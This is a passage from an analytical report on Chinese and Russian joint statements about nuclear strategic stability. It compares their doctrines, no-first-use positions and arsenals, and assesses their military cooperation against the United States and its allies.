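These deployments only partly support the Chinese and Russian argument. A Typhon battery holds 16 missiles. The Tomahawk, its longest-range missile, flies at about the speed of an airliner and needs nearly two hours to cover 1,600 kilometres. A few such batteries could threaten ships, airfields and radars, but they could not disarm China or surprise its leaders within minutes. Hypersonic missiles would be a more serious problem because they could arrive in a fraction of the time. China and Russia have a reasonable case for limiting them, though it would be stronger if either offered to limit its own missiles in return. Russia had promised not to be the first to deploy missiles of the banned class, but NATO dismissed the promise because of the 9M729, and Russia withdrew it in August 2025.

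### AUKUS

Under the AUKUS partnership, announced in September 2021, Australia is to buy at least three nuclear-powered attack submarines from the United States and later build others to a British design. They will carry conventional weapons. American and British submarines are also due to begin rotating through a base in Western Australia in 2027.

The two governments have changed their main objection to AUKUS. In the March 2023 text sent by Dai and Nebenzia, the presidents urged its three members to respect their obligations not to spread weapons of mass destruction. American and British naval reactors run on weapons-grade uranium, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state without nuclear weapons remove submarine fuel from normal inspection, though no such state has yet done so. The three partners answer that Australia will receive sealed reactors and will not enrich uranium or reprocess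 fuel. The precedent is a real concern even if Australia keeps every promise, because another government could use the same exception to hide a weapons programme.

In 2025 China and Russia complained that AUKUS would support American and British nuclear forces in Australia, which belongs to the South Pacific nuclear-free zone. The treaty that created the zone bans the stationing of nuclear weapons but lets each member decide whether to admit foreign ships, so visits by conventionally armed submarines don't break it. But the United States is developing a nuclear cruise missile for its attack submarines, and visits by submarines carrying it would be harder to justify under the treaty.

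Neither objection has much to do with second-strike capability. A better objection is that AUKUS will eventually put more attack submarines in the Pacific, and these can hunt the submarines that carry China's nuclear missiles. The two governments didn't make this argument in either text, perhaps because it would draw attention to how vulnerable the Chinese submarines are.

### What the allies answer

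American allies reply that they are reacting to threats. Finland stayed out of NATO throughout the Cold War, and in January 2022 more Finns still opposed joining than supported it. Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a poll by the Finnish broadcaster Yle found a majority in favour for the first time. Finland joined in April 2023, which more than doubled the length of NATO's land border with Russia. By the Chinese and Russian account, this made the world less stable, but Washington does not seem to have caused it.

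The allies also argue that extended nuclear deterrence keeps them from building their own nuclear weapons. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division of troops, and gave it up under American pressure. In polls, about 70 per cent of South Koreans now say they want their country to have nuclear weapons. In a joint declaration in April 2023, the United States promised South Korea a larger role in nuclear planning, and the South Korean government reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

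In their 2026 statement, China and Russia ask the nuclear powers concerned to abolish extended deterrence. They also warn against Japan acquiring nuclear weapons and worry about "pro-nuclear" governments in Europe. If the allies are right about their own motives, abolishing extended deterrence would make these other dangers more likely. Beijing and Moscow could answer that allies would need no protection if relations improved, but then relations would have to improve first.

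Nuclear sharing is harder for the allies to justify. The United States keeps roughly 100 nuclear bombs at bases in Europe, and several allies train pilots to drop them. China and Russia say this breaks the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear powers to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone. NATO replies that American forces control the bombs in peacetime, and that the Soviet Union knew of the arrangement when it negotiated the treaty in the 1960s. This legal argument is reasonable, but the military case for the bombs is weaker because aircraft would have to carry them through Russian air defences. Their main purpose is to reassure allies.

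The allies also object that the principle of indivisible security, as China and Russia use it, gives the two governments a veto over other countries' security decisions. This objection is justified when they demand that a neighbour stay out of an alliance, but it is weaker when they ask for limits on particular missiles, which the United States itself was willing to discuss in January 2022.

### Russian nuclear weapons in Belarus

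China and Russia once clearly opposed basing nuclear weapons abroad. In the 2019 text that Ma and Polyanskiy sent to the UN, Xi and Putin asked states that practised nuclear sharing to "repatriate all nuclear weapons" from other countries. Russia put a similar ban in its draft treaty of December 2021. On 21 March 2023, Xi and Putin extended the rule to all nuclear powers: "None of the nuclear Powers may deploy nuclear weapons outside their national territories."

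Four days later, Putin announced on television that Russia would base tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus. He said Russia had already helped adapt ten Belarusian aircraft to carry them, crews would start training in April, and a storage site would be ready by 1 July. Russia would keep control of the weapons. Putin said Russia was doing the same thing the United States does in Europe. On 28 March, the Chinese and Russian diplomats nonetheless signed their letter asking the UN to circulate the joint statement, including the ban.

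Russian officials have argued that Belarus is a special case because Russia and Belarus form a "Union State" with a common military doctrine. But Belarus is a separate member of the UN and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. At the Security Council on 31 March, China's deputy ambassador, Geng Shuang, kept to the rule without naming Russia, calling on all nuclear powers to withdraw the nuclear weapons they had based abroad.

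Putin said in June 2023 that the first warheads had arrived in Belarus, and the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, said in December that the deliveries were complete. Satellite images have shown new security works at a depot near the town of Asipovichy. The works are consistent with nuclear storage but don't prove that warheads are there.

By May 2025, China and Russia had dropped their demand for withdrawal. They still condemned nuclear sharing, but only as something that "some nuclear-weapon states" did to threaten others. In 2026 they called on "relevant" nuclear powers and their allies to abolish both nuclear sharing and extended deterrence. The presidents probably did not mean to include Belarus, but read literally, the wording covers it, because Belarus hosts Russian nuclear weapons and Russia promised to protect it in its 2024 nuclear doctrine.

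Russia has also based ground-launched intermediate-range missiles abroad, a practice the two governments condemned in 2025. In December 2025, *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025) presented satellite evidence that Russia was preparing a former airfield near Krichev for the Oreshnik, which can carry up to six nuclear warheads and probably has a range of about 3,500 kilometres. London and Paris, the capitals of two nuclear powers, are each about 2,100 kilometres from the site.

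In Russia's defence, the Belarusian airfield is only five kilometres from the Russian border, so moving the missile there barely shortens its flight, whereas American missiles in the Philippines are thousands of kilometres closer to China than they would be at home. But if the deployment adds so little, Russia had no pressing military reason to break its own rule. The deployment was more likely meant to tie Belarus closer to Russia and to frighten European governments.

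The deployment seems to be lasting. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat*, reported in September that, according to Ukraine's intelligence chief, units of an Oreshnik-equipped brigade were in Belarus. On 18 November the Belarusian foreign minister, Maxim Ryzhenkov, called the nuclear weapons and the Oreshnik a "forced measure" in response to military build-ups in the European Union, according to Vesti's *В МИД Белоруссии объяснили размещение "Орешника" в республике* (2026). American allies justify the weapons they host in much the same way. The three-way declaration issued in Shenzhen on 19 November, available on the Chinese government's website, does not mention weapons based abroad.

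## Do China and Russia mean the same thing by strategic stability?

China and Russia broadly agree about which American weapons and alliances threaten them, but much less about how a nuclear power should behave. Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons first, measures its arsenal against the American one and accepted American inspections for decades. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, has about a seventh as many warheads as Russia and has never let foreign inspectors count them. The two governments say little about these differences in their joint statements.

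### Two national doctrines

Putin approved Russia's current nuclear doctrine on 19 November 2024. The Russian Foreign Ministry's English text, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), lists dangers that Russia wants nuclear deterrence to counter. They include missile defence, intermediate-range missiles, precise non-nuclear weapons, strike systems in space, nuclear weapons on the territory of non-nuclear states, and alliances that expand towards Russia's borders. Nearly all of these also appear in the joint statements. Russia adds a few of its own, such as large exercises near its borders and attempts to isolate part of its territory, possibly Kaliningrad, the Russian region between Poland and Lithuania.

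In the joint statements, however, the two governments ask other states to stop creating these dangers, while Russia's doctrine is to try to contain them with the threat of nuclear weapons.

China set out its position a year later in the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). The Chinese government makes many of the same complaints about missile defence and missiles based abroad, but says its own nuclear weapons serve only to deter other countries from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against China. Li Bin, a nuclear scholar at Tsinghua University, has described this purpose as countering nuclear coercion. On this view, China needs enough nuclear weapons to resist blackmail, not to win a war or make up for a weak army.

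Saalman (2022), in *Navigating Chinese–Russian Nuclear and Space Convergence and Divergence*, is more sceptical. In 2019 the Chinese government called its nuclear forces the "strategic cornerstone" of national sovereignty and security, and Saalman thinks such wording leaves room for a wider role for them.

The two governments also want different things from arms control. Russian diplomats have for several years proposed a new "security equation" with the United States, which would cover all offensive and defensive weapons with strategic effects, whether nuclear or conventional. Russia now adds political conditions. Belousov (2026), in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, told a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in May that no disarmament measure can be separated from the wider military and political situation. (Belousov is an ambassador who shares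 a name with Russia's defence minister.)

It makes sense for Russia's "security equation" to include interceptors and conventional missiles, but each added item gives one side another reason to delay arms cuts. China has no comparable equation. It wants the United States and Russia to cut their larger nuclear arsenals first and says little about how negotiators should count other weapons. A full equation would be awkward for Beijing because it would logically include China's large force of intermediate-range missiles.

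At least one Chinese scholar explains the joint statements using the older, nuclear concept. Ji (2021), in *China and Russia Work Tirelessly to Maintain Global Strategic Stability*, treats the balance between the United States and Russia as the basis of global stability and fears that American missile defence is destroying it. Ji adds that nuclear powers without such defences must then seek a new balance. This argument is close to the reasoning behind the 1972 treaties, and it also gives China a reason to build more weapons.

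### First use and nuclear threats

The Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. Russia withdrew the promise in 1993, when its conventional forces had become much weaker than NATO's. Until 2024, its doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that put "the very existence of the state" in jeopardy. It now allows one if the attack poses a "critical threat" to the sovereignty and territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* explains.

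Under the new doctrine, Russia may also respond with nuclear weapons if it has reliable evidence that large numbers of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones are crossing its border. The doctrine treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack, a rule that fits Ukraine and its Western suppliers. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody outside Russia knows whether the military has changed its actual plans, or whether the "territories" it would defend include the parts of Ukraine that Russia has annexed. Putin replied to critics that the policy is deterrence and that Russia is not trying to scare everyone.

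China has promised since its first nuclear test in October 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". Saalman shows how far Chinese and Russian policies diverge even when officials use the same phrase, "active defence", for their military strategy. In Chinese papers it means striking back after an attack, while Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff, explained it in 2019 as neutralising threats pre-emptively. The Chinese meaning is less clear than it looks, because the character usually translated as "attack" can also mean "violate" or "offend".

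First use of nuclear weapons differs from the disarming first strike that China and Russia accused the United States of preparing in 2025. A country losing a conventional war might fire one or two nuclear weapons to make its opponent stop, without expecting to destroy the opponent's arsenal. Russia's doctrine therefore doesn't directly contradict the joint complaint. But under the narrow concept of stability, the doctrine makes a crisis more dangerous, because an opponent that expects Russia to use nuclear weapons has a reason to attack the launchers before they fire.

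China is the only country to which Russia promises no first use. In 1994, a year after Russia dropped its general pledge, the two agreed not to use nuclear weapons first against each other or aim strategic nuclear weapons at each other. Russia evidently considers no first use suitable for friendly states, whereas China recommends it to rivals.

The difference became more visible during the war in Ukraine. In February 2023 China published a 12-point paper on the conflict that opposed both the use of nuclear weapons and threats to use them (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023). That July the Financial Times reported that Xi had personally warned Putin against nuclear use when they met in March, which the Kremlin denied (Arms Control Association). When a Russian official said Russia's nuclear doctrine would change, China's Foreign Ministry called on all parties to show restraint, which 112.ua's *Borderline*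 interpreted as a reminder to Moscow.

China has generally directed such appeals at everyone. In its 2025 white paper, China asks nuclear-weapon states to abandon "aggressive nuclear deterrence based on the first use of nuclear weapons". The Chinese government probably had the United States in mind, but the description fits Russia's doctrine at least as well.

### China's treaty proposal

China first sent the other four recognised nuclear powers a draft treaty on mutual no first use in January 1994. It revived the idea in February 2024 and presented an outline that July in its Foreign Ministry's *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024). The five would promise never to use nuclear weapons first against one another, and would support a separate treaty protecting states without nuclear weapons. The mutual no-first-use treaty would have no time limit, but a member could leave if extraordinary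 events threatened its supreme interests. The outline does not provide for inspections, require changes to nuclear forces or set a notice period for leaving.

Russia has never openly rejected China's no-first-use proposal. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov first said that Russia was studying it and wanted to know the West's view, TASS reported. The Foreign Ministry then told the Russian newspaper RBK that the idea had to be considered in its military and political context (quoted in Korybko's *Analyzing Russia's Polite Rejection Of China's No-First-Use Nuclear Weapons Treaty Proposal*). In April, Vladimir Yermakov, a senior ministry official, repeated this and said that Russia saw no reason to discuss the idea with Washington (TASS, *No plans for Russia-US debate on China's non-aggression idea for nuclear powers*). By August, Ryabkov saw "grains of reason" in the proposal but said that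 questions about its fate should go to the Western powers first (TASS, *Russia in touch with China over idea of no-first-use agreement*).

Nikolai Sokov, a Russian arms control specialist, explains these replies in *Evaluating Current Arms-control Proposals* (2024), a report from the London think tank IISS. He argues that Russia can't accept a ban on first use in all circumstances, least of all during the war in Ukraine, but can't offend China either. It therefore praises the idea and lets the West take the blame for refusing. This would stop working if Washington showed serious interest, since Russia would then have to disappoint Beijing in public. Sokov's explanation fits the record well, because a government that wanted the treaty could have said it was ready to sign if the others did.

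Dai Huaicheng, who heads a Chinese arms control association, argues the Chinese case in the same IISS report. Dai thinks the pledge would build trust and might allow Russia and the United States to stop keeping missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack. Dai also claims that nuclear war among the five would never break out if all of them made the pledge. That claim is too strong, because a government can break its pledge or withdraw it, as Russia withdrew the Soviet one.

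China and Russia disagree partly about whether to reduce nuclear danger before resolving the underlying conflicts. China proposes a mutual no-first-use pledge as a way to reduce danger while relations are bad. Russia gives "absolute priority" to resolving the conflicts, and Belousov said in 2026 that no model for reducing nuclear danger would be viable without that. The 2025 joint statement is closer to Russia's position because it demands the removal of "root causes". China partly shares this view, since it criticises countries that create crises and then call for risk reduction. But six months after the joint statement, China's white paper again recommended mutual no first use.

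### Parity, limits and other people's arsenals

Russia has long seen rough parity with the United States as part of stability. Kristensen and colleagues identify parity as one motive for its nuclear modernisation, along with prestige, the weakness of its conventional forces and a lasting fear of American missile defence. New START set equal legal limits for both countries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, the central limits were 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and Russia offered to keep observing them.

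The narrow concept of stability doesn't require equal numbers. A country with 600 well-hidden warheads could be safer from a first strike than one with 1,500 in known silos. China relies on this point when it says that it doesn't seek to match anyone. In its white paper it wants the countries with the largest arsenals to make "drastic and substantive reductions", with all nuclear powers joining the negotiations "when conditions are ripe". (In August 2025 it called joining talks with Russia and the United States neither reasonable nor realistic, as Espreso's *China clarifies stance on joining U.S.-Russia nuclear disarmament talks* (2025) reported.)

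China's condition would be very demanding for Russia. In *Triangularity of Nuclear Arms Control*, the Russian scholar Savelyev interprets it to mean that the United States and Russia must first reduce their arsenals to approximately China's level. On current estimates, Russia would have to give up about six of every seven warheads in its military stockpile.

The Russian analyst Vasily Kashin argued in a chapter of Saalman (2017), *China–Russia Relations and Regional Dynamics*, that the growth of China's arsenal also makes Russia less willing to cut its own. He wrote that Russian officials don't consider China a likely threat while its present political system lasts. But weapons programmes run for decades, so Russian planners have to consider even unlikely situations. China's growing arsenal therefore discourages the Russian cuts that China wants before it will negotiate.

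Ryabkov nonetheless said in Beijing in February 2026 that Russia supported China's position on arms control, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Russia can easily support China's refusal to negotiate, but it shows no sign of accepting the cuts that China requires before it will negotiate. Arbatov (2014), in *Engaging China in Nuclear Arms Control*, thought China could join the arms control process gradually, but only if the United States and Russia also revised their own military policies.

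Britain and France are a further complication. Sokov expects Russia to answer any American proposal for three-way missile talks by asking for five-party talks that include them. In 2026 Belousov complained about both countries' nuclear build-ups and about France's new concept of "forward deterrence", which he said was aimed at Russia.

Russia's demand that British and French warheads be counted is based on politics rather than arsenal size. Its doctrine treats aggression by one member of an alliance as aggression by the whole alliance, so Russian planners have reason to add British and French warheads to the American total. A demand based on size would undermine China's case for staying out, because China has more warheads than Britain and France combined, as Breaking Defense (2025) noted. China wants Britain and France to join a no-first-use treaty, which would not require counting warheads,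 and has not made their participation the main obstacle to cuts by the United States and Russia.

### What each side will show

Russia and China are open about different things. Under New START, Russia exchanged data with the United States and allowed inspections. Its last published count, for September 2022, was 1,549 warheads on 540 launchers. But it is deliberately vague about its intentions. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry text, an opponent should be uncertain about the scale, time and place of any nuclear use.

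China argues in its white paper that openness about intentions and policies matters most, and it offers its no-first-use pledge as the best example. It says each state should decide what else to reveal. Rust (2025) observes in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* that the white paper may disappoint readers who wanted more about the arsenal, though more detail was never likely. China does have an agreement with Russia to give notice of missile launches, and it warned several countries before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific in September 2024.

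Secrecy makes some sense for a small nuclear power, because an attacker can't be confident of destroying missiles it hasn't counted. This argument weakens as the arsenal grows and other countries begin to assume the worst. Inspectors can verify whether silos contain missiles but not a country's intentions.

Xi and Putin defended US–Russian verification in 2019, but China had never accepted such verification itself, and Russia later suspended its participation. In January 2025 the US State Department could no longer confirm that Russia had kept to the warhead limit throughout the previous year, though it thought any excess had been small. China and Russia have become more alike in their transparency practices because Russia now reveals less.

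### The minimum-forces clause

The 2016 clause on minimum forces resembles China's own policy. China used almost the same words about its nuclear weapons in a 2015 defence paper and still uses them. Russia prefers to speak of a "sufficient" level. The table shows the two countries' nuclear arsenals. The recent estimates for China come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), and those for Russia come from Kristensen and Korda's work with colleagues. Kristensen and Robert Norris published the 2016 estimates that year.

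| | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads in military stockpile, 2016 | about 260 | about 4,500 |
| Warheads in military stockpile, early 2026 | about 620 | about 4,400 |
| Strategic warheads deployed, early 2026 | perhaps up to 34 | about 1,796 |

China's stockpile has more than doubled since it signed the clause. It grew by roughly 100 warheads a year from 2023, but by only about 20 during 2025. China has also built some 350 new silos and, by American estimates, had filled more than 100 of them by 2025. Kristensen and Korda calculate that it now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, although many are probably empty.

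The Chinese government says that it is making its forces better able to survive an attack and penetrate defences, and that it will never join an arms race. The first claim is plausible. In the earlier example, 30 of a country's 300 warheads survived a first strike. For 30 to get through missile defences after such a strike, the country would need 410 warheads against today's 44 interceptors, or 800 against 200. China has 620 warheads, which is between these figures. The example is only illustrative, but it suggests that a government worried about future defences could sincerely consider the growth of China's arsenal necessary.

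The history fits this explanation less well. Kashin traces the main Chinese programmes to the 1990s, and some to the late 1980s, and denies that they were a reaction to anything Presidents George W. Bush or Obama did. Kashin wrote before the new silo fields, but China was already building those in 2021, long before Golden Dome. The Chinese scholar Tong Zhao argued in the same Saalman volume that shared fears of missile defence were pushing both countries towards similar build-ups. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), Zhao gave more weight to politics, suggesting that Chinese leaders hoped a larger arsenal would make the United States show China more respect. If that is right, part of the growth is not tied to any minimum military requirement.

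Russia's total has barely changed, and the large increase in short-range weapons that the US military predicted around 2020 has not happened. But if 620 warheads are enough for China to deter the United States, it is hard to see why Russia needs 4,400 for the same purpose. Russia would answer that it also wants to deter a conventional attack by NATO, match the United States, and be able to end a war on acceptable terms. These aims help explain its roughly 1,800 short-range warheads, more than any other country has. They also show that the clause does little to restrict a government that decides for itself what its weapons are for.

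Russia's new delivery systems, which Putin presented as answers to American missile defence, go further beyond the minimum, because its older missiles could already overwhelm the present interceptors. Progress has been uneven:

- Russia has 12 missiles with the Avangard hypersonic glider, according to *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026).
- It had not deployed the heavy Sarmat missile by early 2026. A test that May was its first known successful flight since April 2022, and the programme is about eight years late.
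- In October 2025 it tested Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, which it said flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. Deployment is probably several years away.

Burevestnik would be too slow for a surprise attack, so it at least suits its stated purpose of retaliation. Sarmat is harder to justify because it may put ten warheads in one silo, like the missile it replaces, and the 1990 US–Soviet statement aimed to reduce that kind of concentration.

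Neither country can show that it has kept to the clause. China has the better case on the size of its arsenal, and Russia has the better case on how much its arsenal has grown. China could strengthen its case considerably by saying how large it intends its arsenal to become.

### Agreement and common wording

The two governments agree about the dangers of American missile defence, orbital interceptors and missiles near their borders. Each makes these complaints in its own official documents, so neither is making them just to support the other. They also agree that arms control can't be separated from political relations, and both value non-interference as protection against Western pressure, but their priorities differ. In the older doctrines that Saalman compared, Russia expressed concern about attacks from space far more explicitly than China did, and in April 2024 China abstained when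 Russia vetoed a UN resolution on nuclear weapons in orbit.

On the rest, they agree mainly in wording. Both accept "minimum" forces, but Russia needs its nuclear weapons for purposes that China says such weapons should not serve. They jointly condemn nuclear umbrellas and weapons based abroad, yet only China can say that it has never provided either, and Russia's doctrine includes rules for commanding nuclear weapons outside its territory. Both invoke the UN Charter's limits on force, which Russia broke by invading Ukraine. They have sometimes dealt with such difficulties by leaving a subject out. PISM points out that their joint support for removing nuclear weapons from the Korean Peninsula, a goal China in particular had promoted, appeared in 2023 but not in 2024.

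## Do the statements amount to a shared doctrine against the United States?

The joint statements oppose American policy, but they are not a shared military doctrine. China and Russia agree on many of the dangers they face, and their armed forces exercise together several times a year. But no public evidence suggests that either government has changed its nuclear forces because of a joint statement, or that the two plan jointly for nuclear war or have promised to fight for each other. Their most important military cooperation, Russia's help with a Chinese system for detecting missile attacks, goes well beyond anything the statements require.

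### What a shared doctrine would need

A military doctrine sets out what a country's forces should prepare for and how they should fight. NATO in the late 1960s shows what sharing one requires. Its members agreed on the main premises, which were that the Soviet Union might attack western Europe and that a threat to answer any attack with all-out nuclear war was no longer believable. In December 1967 they adopted flexible response, a strategy of meeting a conventional attack with conventional weapons first and using nuclear weapons if that failed. A year earlier they had created a Nuclear Planning Group, in which defence ministers discussed how the alliance might use those weapons. They also accepted risks for one another. The United States kept more than 200,000 soldiers in West Germany, who would have been in the war from its first days.

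Four tests are therefore reasonable for judging whether China and Russia share a doctrine: agreed premises, guidance for forces, joint planning and sacrifices made for each other. This standard is high, but two states could meet it without copying NATO's committees. War plans can stay secret for decades, so a lack of public evidence counts less against joint planning than against the other three.

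### Alliance, diplomacy or self-defence

Several writers see something close to a shared doctrine. Bogusz and Rodkiewicz of the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw call the relationship a "de facto alliance" meant to replace the post-Cold War order with one centred on China. Lithuania's State Security Department describes the joint exercises and patrols as an attempt to deter the United States and its allies. Vasily Kashin made a milder case in the Carnegie Endowment's *Tacit Alliance* (2019), arguing that military cooperation with China does virtually nothing to reduce Russia's security and creates difficulties for the United States.

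These writers can also cite the general statement that Xi and Putin signed on 8 May 2025, the day the third statement on strategic stability appeared. In it they promised to coordinate their response to American "double containment", according to Xinhua's *China, Russia to enhance coordination to counter U.S. "double containment"* (2025). Two governments that see themselves as targets of a single policy and promise a coordinated response have at least the beginnings of a common strategy.

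*Russia's Pacific submarine fleet* (2026), from the Australian think tank ASPI, argues that Russia now depends so heavily on China that it cannot let China lose a war over Taiwan, and that allied planners should therefore allow for Russian submarines taking part. Russia has eight nuclear-powered attack submarines in the region, which would roughly double the number on China's side.

ASPI is probably right about Russia's interest, but Russia could act on it without fighting. China also had a strong interest in Russia not losing in Ukraine, but it sent no forces. Instead, it bought Russian oil and sold Russia machine tools and electronics. Russia could support China in much the same way.

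A more modest view is that the statements are diplomacy and bind neither side. PISM, which found no coherent joint policy towards other countries in the general statements of 2022 to 2025, comes closest to this view. On this view, each government gets the other to endorse its complaints, looks less isolated and remains free to act as it likes. The best evidence is that Russia readily set aside the joint rule against basing nuclear weapons abroad when it chose to put its own in Belarus, and China did not break with Russia over it.

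The similar statements may also come from two separate states responding in similar ways to similar dangers. Tong Zhao argued this about missile defence in the 2017 volume edited by Saalman, and the two governments describe their own conduct in roughly these terms. Golden Dome is meant to stop both countries' missiles, and the United States has allies next to both, so Chinese and Russian planners would probably write similar complaints even if they never spoke to each other.

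Dan Smith, then director of the Stockholm institute that published the volume, wrote in its preface that China and Russia had begun to draw closer before the crisis in Ukraine. He wrote that this happened largely independently of the United States, because both countries wanted more influence in their regions and in the world. If so, American weapons explain only part of the partnership. Smith also thought the two countries were not forming an alliance.

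### Missile defence exercises and early warning

Joint missile defence exercises are the military cooperation most closely connected to strategic stability, and they began four weeks before Xi and Putin signed the first statement. The two militaries held a computer-simulated exercise for command staff in Moscow on 23–28 May 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Military Activities in Asia* (2026). They held a second in Beijing in December 2017.

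China and Russia did not hold their third joint anti-missile exercise until December 2025. Business Recorder's *China and Russia hold third joint anti-missile drills on Russian territory* (2025) reported that the two countries had held talks on missile defence and strategic stability the month before, and that China's defence ministry said the exercise was not aimed at any third party. Three exercises in almost ten years is not many, and a simulation doesn't require either side to share real radar data. Still, it is hard to think of a country other than the United States or North Korea whose missiles could plausibly threaten both.

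Russia's help with early warning is more significant. On 3 October 2019, Putin told the Valdai Discussion Club, an annual meeting of foreign-policy experts, that Russia was helping China build a system to detect missile attacks. He said only Russia and the United States had such a system. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Exports Its Missile Early Warning Knowhow to China* quotes him praising an "unprecedented level of mutual trust" in the same session. *Russia Aiding China On Missile Early Warning System* (Dahlgren, 2019) notes that China had several long-range radars at the time but no national warning network.

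The terms of the arrangement are secret. Trenin (2019) inferred in *How Cozy Is Russia and China's Military Relationship?* that China wasn't buying a complete system, and that Russia would help it build or upgrade radars, satellites and centres for analysing the data. Neither government has said publicly which parts are working or whether the two countries share warnings.

In the earlier example, a country with 300 missiles faced 200 interceptors, which could stop every missile that survived a first strike. If early warning let the country launch all 300 before the first warheads landed, 250 would get through, and an attacker who expected this would have little to gain from striking first. But a government that is ready to launch on warning may also launch on a false alarm, which is another danger to first-strike stability.

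Russia's help with China's early warning is also the best evidence that Russia accepts a disadvantage for China's sake. In *How China is relying on Russia to achieve 'strategic stability'*, Duchâtel asked whether Russia might be undermining its own nuclear superiority over China to strengthen China against the United States. In principle it is, because a China that can launch on warning is harder for any country to disarm, including Russia. Kashin's view that Russia loses virtually nothing is compatible with this if Russia never expects to need that superiority. In that case, the help shows that Russia trusts China considerably, though it sacrifices little.

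An older agreement deals with the danger that China and Russia pose to each other. In October 2009 they agreed to notify each other of launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, and in December 2020 they extended it for ten years. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a similar agreement in 1988 while they were still adversaries, so the China–Russia agreement is weak evidence about whether the two are allies.

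### Bombers, ships and submarines

Chinese and Russian bombers first patrolled together on 23 July 2019, over the Sea of Japan and the East China Sea. South Korean fighters fired warning shots at a Russian aircraft that day. The eleventh patrol, on 27 June 2026, lasted six hours, and American and Japanese fighters intercepted it (Satam, *U.S. F-35As and Japanese F-15Js Intercept Massive Russian and Chinese Bomber Patrol*, 2026). A Chinese expert quoted in Global Times' *China, Russia conduct 11th joint strategic air patrol* (2026) emphasised that the bombers flew with fighter escorts, electronic warfare aircraft and aerial refuelling. A real long-range attack would need all of these.

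The patrols came much closer to the United States in July 2024, when two Chinese and two Russian bombers flew together near Alaska for the first time. According to the Congressional Research Service, General Christopher Cavoli, then the American commander in Europe, told Congress that Chinese bombers had taken off from the same airbase as Russian ones for the first time, and that China's nuclear-capable H-6N bomber had joined its first combined patrol. Access to Russian bases lets Chinese bombers threaten parts of North America that are harder to reach from China.

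Another flight shows Russia using its forces to support China in a dispute with Japan. In November 2025 the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which would allow Japan to use force. The following month Chinese and Russian bombers flew towards Tokyo before turning back. *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had never flown towards Tokyo together before. Russia has its own territorial dispute with Japan, so it wasn't acting only as a favour to China, but the timing suited Beijing.

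The Chinese and Russian navies completed their sixth joint patrol in the Pacific in July 2026, according to *China, Russia wrap up joint maritime patrol* (Chen and Guo, 2026). Two Chinese destroyers, a Chinese supply ship and a Russian frigate sailed from Qingdao to Vladivostok. China Military Online's *China-Russia maritime joint patrol ends after Pacific mission* (2026) described the patrol as part of an annual plan, unrelated to current events. The ships passed through the Sea of Okhotsk, where Russia has long sheltered submarines carrying nuclear missiles. Letting Chinese warships in shows some trust, although crews of surface ships on an agreed route learn little about where submarines hide.

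Russia and China held their first joint submarine patrol after an exercise in August 2025, sending the Russian submarine Volkhov and a Chinese submarine through the Sea of Japan and the East China Sea, according to TASS's *Russian, Chinese submarines conduct first joint patrol in Asia-Pacific region* (2025). Both were diesel-electric, not the nuclear-powered kind that carries each country's long-range missiles. During another exercise in July 2026, Chinese military media showed submarines of the two navies in the same picture for the first time. An expert in Global Times' *Chinese, Russian submarines seen together for first time in drill* (2026) took this as a sign of unusual trust.

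Joint military exercises and patrols have become more varied, but their number hasn't grown steadily. Lin and colleagues counted 14 in 2024 and only six in 2025, the fewest since 2020. (The Congressional Research Service, which required two sources for each event, counted 11 in 2024.) Lin and colleagues suggest that the 75th anniversary of diplomatic relations may have raised the 2024 figure and that the war in Ukraine may have left Russia with less time and fewer resources in 2025. American intelligence agencies judged in 2025 that the two governments used high-profile exercises mainly to signal the strength of their ties.

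The two militaries also remain far from able to fight as a single force. The Congressional Research Service reports that their units often operate side by side, following detailed scripts, without a combined command. Since 2017 they have planned their cooperation in five-year road maps, reportedly at Russia's request. The unpublished road map for 2021 to 2025 was reportedly meant to guide strategic exercises and joint patrols. As far as outsiders can tell, this joint planning covers training rather than war.

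### What the two governments have not promised

China and Russia have chosen not to promise each other military help. Their 2001 friendship treaty, which Xi and Putin extended by five years in May 2026, requires them to consult if one of them faces a threat of aggression. The treaty that China and the Soviet Union signed in 1950 required each to give the other military help by all means at its disposal. Both countries still make that kind of promise elsewhere. China has a defence treaty with North Korea, and Russia signed one in June 2024, before North Korean troops joined its war against Ukraine.

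China and Russia regularly say in public that they have chosen not to form an alliance. In October 2026 their prime ministers again described the relationship as non-aligned, non-confrontational and not directed at third countries, in a communiqué published by Xinhua. The claim that it is not directed at third countries is hard to believe after the promise to resist "double containment". The claim that it is non-aligned is more credible because it weakens deterrence. If Washington believes it, it has less reason to fear that a war with one country will become a war with both.

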